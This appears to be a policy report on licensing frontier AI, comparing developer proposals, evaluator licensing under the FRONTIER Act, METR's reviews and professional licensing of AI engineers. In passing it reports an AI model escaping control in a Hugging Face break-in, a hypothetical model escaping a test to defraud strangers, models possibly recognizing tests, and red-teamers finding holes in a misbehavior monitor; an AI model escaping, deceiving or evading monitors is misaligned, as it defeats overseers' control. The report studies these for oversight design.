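The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's blueprint describes the preemption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would do the assessing. Companies would benefit as soon as preemption took effect, but the government would still have to build most of the system meant to replace the state laws.

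The difference between the two companies' proposals would matter most if a test found that a model gave serious help with biological weapons and the developer released it anyway. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the public would learn of the finding, and the developer might lose customers or face lawsuits. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could also seek a fine or a ban. Under *Certified Safe*, the release itself would be illegal.

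Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's June proposal would clearly have required a report of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's proposal, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's proposal calls for reports on incidents involving deployed models, and one of the two models in the break-in was an unreleased prototype.

### Amodei's second gate

By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to act earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. The law would let the government block risky training as well as releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

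The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Without it, each model could speed up work on its successor until people could no longer keep track. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. If a company produced a new generation every six months, the legal wait would take up a third to a half of the cycle. The company could keep using its older models during the wait, so research would slow but not stop.

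A waiting period is easier to write into law than a safety standard because officials only have to count days. A wait does not make a model safe by itself, but it helps if people use the time to examine the model and someone can extend the wait when they find a problem. Deciding whether to extend it still requires a standard.

| Design | Before training | At release | If the model looks dangerous |
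|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Agency must give permission | Agency must give permission | Agency refuses, suspends or revokes the certificate |
| Anthropic, June | No permission needed | Developer tests the model and publishes the results | Agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on use |
| OpenAI, June | No permission needed | Government tests the model by a deadline | Government recommends changes and the developer decides |
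| Amodei, November | Government can block risky training | Outside testing | Government can block the model |

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the plan as a step forward but thinks it is far too weak. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an international agreement and should pause now to seek one. If this is right, no domestic license would be enough, however well written. A license would still be useful, because a government that cannot control training at home could hardly promise another country to do so.

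### Limits based on what a model has learned

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another kind of threshold, based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its initial training. A perplexity of 2 means that the prediction is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

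Companies would agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet an agreed milestone. These would be promises between companies, but a government could make the same limits conditions of a training license.

One clear advantage of loss over compute is that it doesn't change when a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss was much better than compute alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

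Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious problems with using it as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private computer code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI may not mean the same as 0.8 at Anthropic. An agency could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

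Kaplan's other main objection, that loss ignores everything a model learns after its initial training, is harder to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan uses, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would treat them the same. Kaplan warns that companies held back by such a limit would turn to more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". An agency could use loss to decide which models to examine, but it would still have to test the finished model before deciding whether to allow its release.

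## Who would test the models, and who would license the testers?

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June framework, a developer would hire an outside evaluator to judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The bill would therefore have the government license evaluators, and Anthropic recommends exploring the idea.

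Licensing evaluators would also be less work for a government than licensing models. The agency would judge the methods and independence of perhaps a dozen organizations, which would do the slow work of examining each developer. Demand for that work was growing by the autumn. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge means little unless someone decides which evaluators are qualified. Anthropic had conceded in its June framework that a mature group of independent evaluators did not yet exist.

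### How an evaluator would get and lose its license

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would make very large developers hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would issue the licenses.

An applicant's plan would describe its tests, how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer makes them, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary would have to confirm that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and find "every element" of the plan adequate to ensure acceptable safety in the models the applicant assesses. Nobody has methods that can ensure this, so an official who read the words strictly would license no one. Because the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the department licenses the first one able to take on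 work, an administration that disliked the system could stop it from starting by rejecting every applicant.

The department would have to revoke a license if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO strayed seriously from the plan or lost its independence, or if technology had made its methods obsolete. Under the harshest rule, an IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This would give an IVO a strong reason to report every doubt, including minor ones that might obscure the serious ones.

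Revoking an IVO's license would be awkward if there were only two or three IVOs, because each very large developer must have one. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

The bill does less to make IVOs financially independent. They must disclose their funding sources, but each developer still chooses its own IVO. For the compliance audits that large developers need, the bill forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Section 5 doesn't repeat those bans for IVOs, though the department could add them in its rules on conflicts of interest. Even then, an IVO's customers would be a handful of AI companies, and it is hard to see how an organization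 that earned all its income from them could be independent of the industry.

### Access, signatures and deadlines

Once hired, an IVO could demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. It would assess risks from internal use as well as release, so it could examine a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

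A lead assessor would sign each report and certify four things:

- The report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.
- The IVO was qualified to do the work.
- The IVO has no conflicts of interest.
- The assessment followed the department's rules.

The named person who signs the report puts their reputation at risk, but they vouch only for the report, not the model. Section 5 forbids an IVO from knowingly misleading but sets no fine. The main penalty is losing the license, although lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

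An IVO must also report between regular assessments if it learns that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. In the table, days run from when the developer receives the report.

| Step | Regular assessment | Report between assessments |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the department and the developer at the same time | At least every six months | Within 7 days of deciding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds |
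| Developer tells the IVO how it will respond | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on that response | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer reports to the department | By day 30 | By day 21 |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | By day 30 | Not required |

The department gets the IVO's report on the same day as the developer, so a company could not hide a bad one from the department. The public has less access. The developer need not publish a report made between assessments, though such a report is likely to contain the most alarming news. The bill also exempts assessment reports held by the department from freedom of information requests, but state attorneys general could ask to receive them.

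If an IVO decides that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, so that the secretary can consider an emergency order. The bill defines "imminent" only as present or impending, so an IVO that expected the danger to arise in a year would probably have to use the slower procedure. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious accident.

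### Protection from lawsuits

A licensed IVO would be almost impossible to sue over a catastrophe. The bill bars all claims for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model the IVO assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct". A company that lost its factories could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the danger. Claimants in death and injury cases would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had let the case proceed. Even then, an IVO that had followed its legal duties would not be liable.

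Immunity does less to weaken an IVO's incentive to be careful when the IVO has few assets, for the reason Shavell gave about people who cannot pay. Suppose a small IVO has $70 million in assets, and sloppy work raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm to society is $100 million, but the IVO can lose only what it owns, so liability would add $7,000 to its expected costs, and immunity would remove only that amount. Now suppose its license is worth $50 million in future earnings, and the department has a 5 percent chance of catching the sloppy work and revoking the license. The expected loss is $2.5 million, more than 350 times as much. Competent inspection by the department would therefore give a small evaluator a much stronger incentive to be careful than lawsuits would.

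But Anthropic also uses Accenture, a global consulting firm that could pay large damages, so immunity would remove a reason for such a firm to be careful. Without any protection, though, it might refuse the work, since victims would sue whoever had the most money. Congress could instead cap damages at a multiple of the fee, or withdraw the protection in cases of gross negligence. The immunity covers only the IVO, so victims could still sue the developer.

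### What METR could and could not tell

The nonprofit METR has so far come closest to doing an IVO's work, but it has no license or legal powers, so it sees only what developers agree to show it.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models from February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part of its argument on eight claims, much like a safety case. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use in secret, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. The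 report also lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the chance that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

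Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

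The verdict "low" alone doesn't show how soon it might stop being true. If a model is safe because it is not very capable, a more capable successor needs a new safety argument. An IVO with the same doubts could hardly certify that the safeguards were adequate, but it could list their weaknesses, as the bill requires. This information would be lost if a license required only a pass or a fail from evaluators.

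Anthropic has since given METR much better access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company gave up its veto over METR's conclusions but can still demand redactions.

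The results came on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep information from rival developers. The reviewers had seen little for their October review, which they could publish in full. They saw far more in November but could show the public less of what had persuaded them. A law could ease this problem by letting officials read the full version, as the FRONTIER Act would.

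Tests can produce firmer findings than reviews of a company's paperwork. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee and a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving AI. They found several new vulnerabilities. One METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Another team can confirm that a particular defense fails, whereas an overall risk rating depends much more on judgment.

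### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR's staff are too close to the people they examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

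Gyges is right that METR lacks formal authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. A license backed by a legal right of access would fix this. The social ties are harder to fix, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them often come from a small professional circle. Companies also give METR access to models and an allowance of tokens for using them in its research, both of which it could lose by being too harsh.

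METR's published record is some evidence against the charge that it is too lenient. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. But the published reviews don't show whether METR would have been harsher without ties to the industry.

Deep access also makes an evaluator a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. An IVO that worked for several developers could hold secrets from all of them. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to protect any access that someone could misuse.

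### Stopping evaluator shopping

Letting developers choose their evaluators can make a testing system weak even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose there are five evaluators, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model. If the government assigns one at random, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer can find out which evaluators would pass the model before hiring one, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If the government instead assigned two evaluators and required both to approve, the chance would fall to 4 percent, but the model would need a second assessment.

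Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators, for example on how rigorously they reason in public. In high-stakes cases, the government could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random. The government or an industry-wide fund could pay evaluators, so that none depended on one developer's fees. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a company they had examined.

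Good evidence for this package comes from another industry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. It later added bonuses for accuracy. Auditors under the old system had often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Those under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories they audited then cut pollution.

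The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would work alone. The repeat measurements were probably important, and they are the hardest part to copy in AI testing, because a technician can measure a chimney's smoke again but no instrument measures the chance that a model will escape its developer's control.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of the talk about verifying safety is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Evaluators should therefore spend more effort producing new evidence and should publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Ratings of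 the kind Anthropic suggests would also depend on publication, since an agency cannot rate public reasoning that a developer has redacted. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Voluntary certification or government testing

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball had earlier proposed a way to use private evaluators without forcing any developer to hire one. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm that users did with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

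Ball, drawing on the "regulatory markets" idea of Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, expects competition to keep compliance costs low and encourage better methods of oversight. Competition could also favor the most lenient body, so Ball proposes an unusual safeguard. If the commission revoked a body's license for negligence, every developer that body had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because another client's disaster could expose the company to lawsuits. But the punishment is so broad that the commission might hesitate to use it, especially if one body had certified most of the industry.

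The scheme also attracts developers only if they fear lawsuits. A developer would join if certification cost $20 million a year and saved it $50 million in expected damages. That saving would disappear if courts decided that developers are rarely responsible for what users do. Victims would bear part of the cost of this protection, because they would lose claims against the developer. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

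The protection would not cover harm caused by a developer's own use of a model. In Ball's example, published more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI model escapes from a secure test and begins defrauding strangers. OpenAI could be sued for that whether or not it was certified.

The simplest way to stop developers from paying their own testers is for the government to do the testing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, and the Commerce Department's CAISI tested GPT-5.6. Anthropic thinks the ideal would be a government agency that could do the whole assessment, and that it might eventually replace private evaluators. Officials can also use classified knowledge of how hackers or weapons programs work. But they have their own conflicts of interest, since a government may want its national companies to win a race with China, or may favor one company over another.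 The US government also did not publish its tests of GPT-5.6. Private evaluators who had to publish their results could expose a bad official judgment, so a legislature might want both kinds of tester.

| | FRONTIER Act | Ball's 2025 proposal | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Very large developers must | Any developer that wants protection from lawsuits | Whoever the law or an agreement covers |
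| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer | No choice; the agency does the work |
| What happens to a careless evaluator | Loses its license | Loses its license, and its clients lose their protection | Legislators or courts must correct the agency |

### When auditors got a regulator

American accountants have already been through a change like the one the FRONTIER Act proposes. Before 2002, the firms that audited listed companies largely regulated themselves, with big firms reviewing one another's work. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. Around the time of the collapse, a rival firm, Deloitte, reviewed Andersen's auditing and gave it a clean report.

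Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can bar them from auditing listed companies. The law banned auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate every five years, and gave the choice of auditor to directors independent of management. Companies still pay their own auditors. Fees on listed companies fund most of the oversight board's work, so it does not have to please the auditors.

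The best evidence suggests that inspection helped. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared companies before and after the board began inspecting their auditors, which happened at different times for different auditors. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings surprises after inspections began, a sign that they trusted the figures more. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

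Audits remained far from reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits inspected, and in 39 percent the next year. Inspectors pick riskier audits on purpose, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Senior staff at KPMG also tried to cheat the inspectors by obtaining secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and improving the paperwork for them. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

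An AI regulator could copy several of these rules right away, such as the ban on consulting for clients, the rotation of lead assessors and the surprise inspections. But the board's inspectors can check an audit against detailed accounting and auditing standards that took decades to develop. Inspectors of IVOs would at first have no comparable standard for judging whether an evaluator's verdict on a model was right. They could still check whether the evaluator had spent enough time, had enough access and reported its tests honestly.

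## What would licensing AI engineers involve?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a lead assessor would sign a report on a very large developer's model, but the people who built the model would not have to sign anything. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), a Washington University Law Review article by Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma, proposes making builders personally accountable. People who build commercial AI products would need a license, as doctors do, and could lose it for careless work. Sharma argues that companies profit from speed and officials know too little to write detailed rules, so the law should regulate the engineers whose decisions cause or prevent harm.

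The proposal covers commercial AI in general, from hiring software to chatbots, so it would apply to far more people than a license for frontier developers would.

### How the profession would work

Licensing would start with training. Many leading universities already offer AI degrees with similar courses, but very few require classes in safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make such classes a condition of accreditation. Graduates would then have to prove their competence to a licensing board. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, lets the board decide whether to require an exam, a particular degree or some years of work.

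States license most American professions, but Sharma wants a single federal board because AI products cross state lines. Doctors who control medical boards have used them to keep competitors out, so Sharma suggests dividing the board's seats equally between practicing AI engineers and people outside the profession. Congress could also let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the profession's standards.

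The board would first have to define AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model would. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would need no license, by analogy with a doctor who studies a new treatment in a laboratory and so is not treating patients. This distinction is hard to make inside a frontier developer, where research and products overlap. For example, engineers who worked only on the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in might have needed no license.

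The board and professional associations would then write binding guidelines on technical and ethical decisions. Sharma's example is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. To write it, thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing drafts and answering public criticism. Sharma calls today's AI standards "threadbare" by comparison. At the psychiatrists' pace, an AI manual begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be ready in late 2028. Sharma expects a profession to begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later.

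Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the rules. After an investigation, the board could impose a fine or more training, limit the engineer to certain kinds of work, or suspend or revoke the license. Injured people could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never been the engineer's customers. Sharma expects that employers would pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, and would therefore have a reason not to push their staff to take risks.

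Insurance could compensate a patient for a wrong diagnosis but not the victims of a catastrophe, so for the largest risks the main deterrent would have to be the threat of losing a career. Suppose an engineer earns $600,000 a year, could earn $200,000 in work that needs no license, and plans to work for ten more years. The license is worth $4 million to the engineer. The employer offers a $100,000 bonus for shipping on time, which would mean skipping a required test. If the board has a 5 percent chance of finding out and revoking the license, the engineer's expected loss is $200,000, so the bonus is not worth taking. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is $80,000, which is less than the bonus. Sharma concedes that medical boards enforce their standards too weakly because they lack money and staff, and wants the government to fund an AI board generously.

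### An engineer told to ship

Sharma's main example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Within months, developers had produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how the disease would spread. They built, tested and launched some of these in four weeks. In one review that Sharma cites, reviewers examined 62 models that read chest scans and found none fit for clinical use, which they blamed on basic errors in training and testing. Hospitals were already using some of the tools.

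Suppose a manager at one of these companies tells an engineer to ship a scan reader that the team has tested only on the scans it was trained on. Without a licensing law, the engineer can comply, or object and perhaps lose the job. Under Sharma's proposal, a guideline would forbid the shortcut, and the engineer could cite it when refusing. The manager could not get around this by giving the work to someone else, because that person would need a license too. If the company shipped the tool anyway, a coworker or a hospital could complain to the board. The professional standards Sharma proposes would also require engineers to document their decisions, which would help the board and any patient who sued. Doctors already have this kind of protection, since a hospital cannot order them to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them carelessly.

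The example suits the proposal well because experts already knew these shortcuts were errors. But an engineer at a frontier developer may have no rule to cite. A new model might score 15 percent higher than the last one on a test of hacking skill, and the profession has no agreed score at which the engineer should refuse to release it. *Certified Safe* found the same gap when it tried to describe requirements for approving models, and giving the job to a profession would not fill it quickly.

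Sharma says that medical AI tools would "either be built responsibly or not be built at all". In a pandemic, not building a tool that would have worked could also lead to deaths.

### Does a profession need agreed rules first?

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, asks whether courts should judge AI developers as they judge doctors and lawyers. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonable person would have done, and it can find that a whole industry has been careless. In a malpractice case, the jury may ask only whether the professional followed the customs of the field. If experts disagree, following a respectable minority view is enough.

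The professional standard can be more lenient than the ordinary one, although people often assume it is stricter. Suppose every AI company tests its models for two weeks, and a jury thinks that two months would have been reasonable. The jury could hold a developer liable for ordinary negligence but not for malpractice. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Choi's article notes that developers might face far greater liability under the ordinary standard. Sharma regards the professional standard as fair protection for diligent engineers working in an uncertain field. The standard protects the public only if the profession's customs are good, so Sharma's plan depends heavily on the binding guidelines.

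Choi thinks the professional standard makes sense under three conditions: the work requires judgment because the science is uncertain, even competent work sometimes causes serious harm, and society needs the service anyway. In early 2024, Choi thought AI met the second condition and, for the time being, the first. But developers use similar methods, so they might come to agree on good practice, and juries could then apply the ordinary standard.

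The third condition was the larger obstacle, because Choi did not think society depended on AI the way it depends on medicine. The closest comparison was early aviation. A leading 1930s summary of American law classed flying as "ultrahazardous", and courts made operators pay for crashes regardless of fault. Choi favored the same strict liability for AI, at least until society came to depend on it.

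Sharma says Choi is doubtful because AI engineering is young and lacks agreed standards, and replies that these are reasons to create a profession. Sharma argues that its institutions would gather the knowledge engineers already have and force the field to mature. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to wait for agreement, but it only partly answers Choi, who sees disagreement among experts as a reason to use the professional standard. Choi has since moved closer to Sharma, writing in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (September 2024) that the professional standard is "arguably" the better fit because practices are changing so quickly.

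Sharma says courts will refuse to apply the professional standard unless a formal licensing system exists. Choi disagrees, arguing that licenses are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since courts applied malpractice law to doctors and lawyers when both professions were poorly trained and badly organized. If Choi is right, judges could create the malpractice part of Sharma's plan without waiting for Congress, but not a board with the power to stop a careless engineer from working.

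The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that licensing AI engineers is practical. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, a short blog post about a draft of Sharma's article, Schneier (2024) notes that people have debated licenses for software engineers for decades, and writes, "I can see the appeal, but it never seemed feasible." Schneier does not explain why, but one reader commented that in a fast-moving field, a licensing system would end up teaching and testing obsolete skills.

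*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) reports that every Canadian province and territory restricts the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work itself differently. The national body for engineering regulators has found this troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development. A board licensing AI engineers would have the same trouble separating them from everyone else who writes code.

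### Licensing only the person who signs

NiFhaolain and colleagues at University College Dublin would avoid most of that difficulty by licensing far fewer people. Legislation would list the kinds of AI system that need approval from an "AI Architect", and only Architects would need a license. The Architect would check the data, make sure the team followed good practice, and approve any substantial change to the system or the setting in which people use it. Other programmers could work as they do now.

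An Architect's duty to the public would come before any duty to the employer. An Architect dismissed for refusing to sign could sue for wrongful dismissal. In-house lawyers already work under similar rules, whereas a company can overrule its "ethics lead" or abolish the job. Sharma relies more on the company's fear of malpractice claims, which might not help an engineer whose manager thinks a lawsuit is unlikely. Even under the Dublin proposal, a company could still hire a more compliant Architect next time, much as a developer might shop for a lenient evaluator.

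The proposal also requires Architects to carry insurance. The Dublin researchers found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must have it. Practitioners in all 69 could damage people's health, safety or rights, and the researchers argue that AI developers can too.

The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers in the United States, would cover more people. It wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with "a direct impact on public safety" to meet the standards of an engineering license. Upgrades would have to meet the same standard of care as the original launch. The society's members could gain work and status from such a rule. The public-safety test clearly covers software that runs a water plant, but it is less clear whether it covers a general-purpose model that a criminal might ask for help in attacking one.

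### Responsible charge and the seal

Engineering law can already make one person answer for a team's work. A licensed engineer takes "responsible charge" of a project. The *Professional Engineers Act* (2025), published by California's engineering board, defines this as "independent control and direction" of the work, using the engineer's own skill and judgment. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 6735*, the engineer must sign, seal and date civil engineering plans before anyone may build from them, and drafts must carry a label such as "not for construction". An AI law could require a licensed engineer to seal a model before customers used it, and to label earlier versions "not for deployment".

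Sharma illustrates what the seal means with the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change orally, assuming that the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. The engineer later argued that each member of the team was responsible for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and decided that whoever seals a design answers for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, so the person who gave final approval would answer for everything from the training data to the attacks testers staged against the model.

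This rule is harsh because no individual can master every part of a frontier model. But it gives the signer a strong reason to question colleagues, and it prevents a large team from spreading the blame until nobody is responsible.

### The exemption that would swallow the rule

Many engineers never need a license or a seal. California's industrial exemption (*Business and Professions Code section 6747*) covers a "manufacturing, mining, public utility, research and development, or other industrial corporation" and its employees when they work on the company's own products, systems or services. Contractors and temporary staff count as employees, but civil engineers are not exempt.

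A company that develops its own AI model fits the description almost exactly. If a state added AI engineers to a law like California's, it would exempt most of the people it meant to license. In Texas, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers, a company's own staff can work on its products without a license, but consulting firms are not exempt. If a legislature copied this rule for AI, an outside firm that examined a model might need licensed engineers while the developer that built it did not.

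The exemption also weakens Sharma's argument that licensing is a familiar system in every other form of engineering, "from civil to electrical". Many electrical engineers who design products for their employers are exempt, and their work resembles AI development more than bridge-building does.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers defends the exemption in *Industrial Exemption* (2014), arguing that a company with proper insurance and safeguards has enough at stake in the quality of its products to protect the public without licensed staff. Like the case for relying on lawsuits, this argument is convincing only when the company can pay for the harm it might cause. NSPE wants states to abolish the exemptions so that someone in the chain of decisions has a duty to put safety above every other interest.

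Even engineers who do dangerous work can be exempt from licensing. On September 13, 2018, high-pressure gas entered low-pressure pipes in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, causing explosions and fires. They damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018). The agency urged every state to require a licensed engineer to approve gas projects. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* quoted an official who complained that every state licenses people who cut hair, while 31 exempted those who design gas systems.

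Massachusetts ended its exemption for public utilities. Danielle Boykin of NSPE later reported that the agency's recommendation still applied only there. NSPE counted 53 states and territories with some exemption, and admitted that licensing every engineer would not prevent every disaster. If most states did not change their laws even after an explosion, legislators who want to license AI engineers should rule out the exemption in the first draft of their bill.

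### What would a signature certify?

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. A law that holds an engineer responsible for code must therefore specify what the engineer has to do when an AI model writes it.

Existing engineering rules give a partial answer. The Alabama Administrative Code requires an engineer in responsible charge to have made the technical decisions in the design and to have used professional judgment. In North Carolina, according to a 2026 ethics program from the state's transportation department (NCDOT), the engineer must have the authority to change or reject work while it is under way and must be able to answer questions about the decisions behind it. Someone who asks Claude for a program, glances at the result and approves it would fail both states' tests. They might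 pass if they had planned the program, set limits on what it could do and studied the important parts.

The volume of code makes careful study difficult. Suppose an engineer can read 2,000 lines closely in a day, while the AI agents working for that engineer write 40,000. The engineer can check only 5 percent of the code, so if they pick lines at random, they have a 95 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a single line. The engineer could ask a second AI model to check everything, but it might overlook the same kinds of mistake, and the engineer would then be vouching for a model that no board can discipline. The board could forbid engineers to approve code they have not read. In this example, that rule would cut the team's output to a twentieth, and companies would oppose it.

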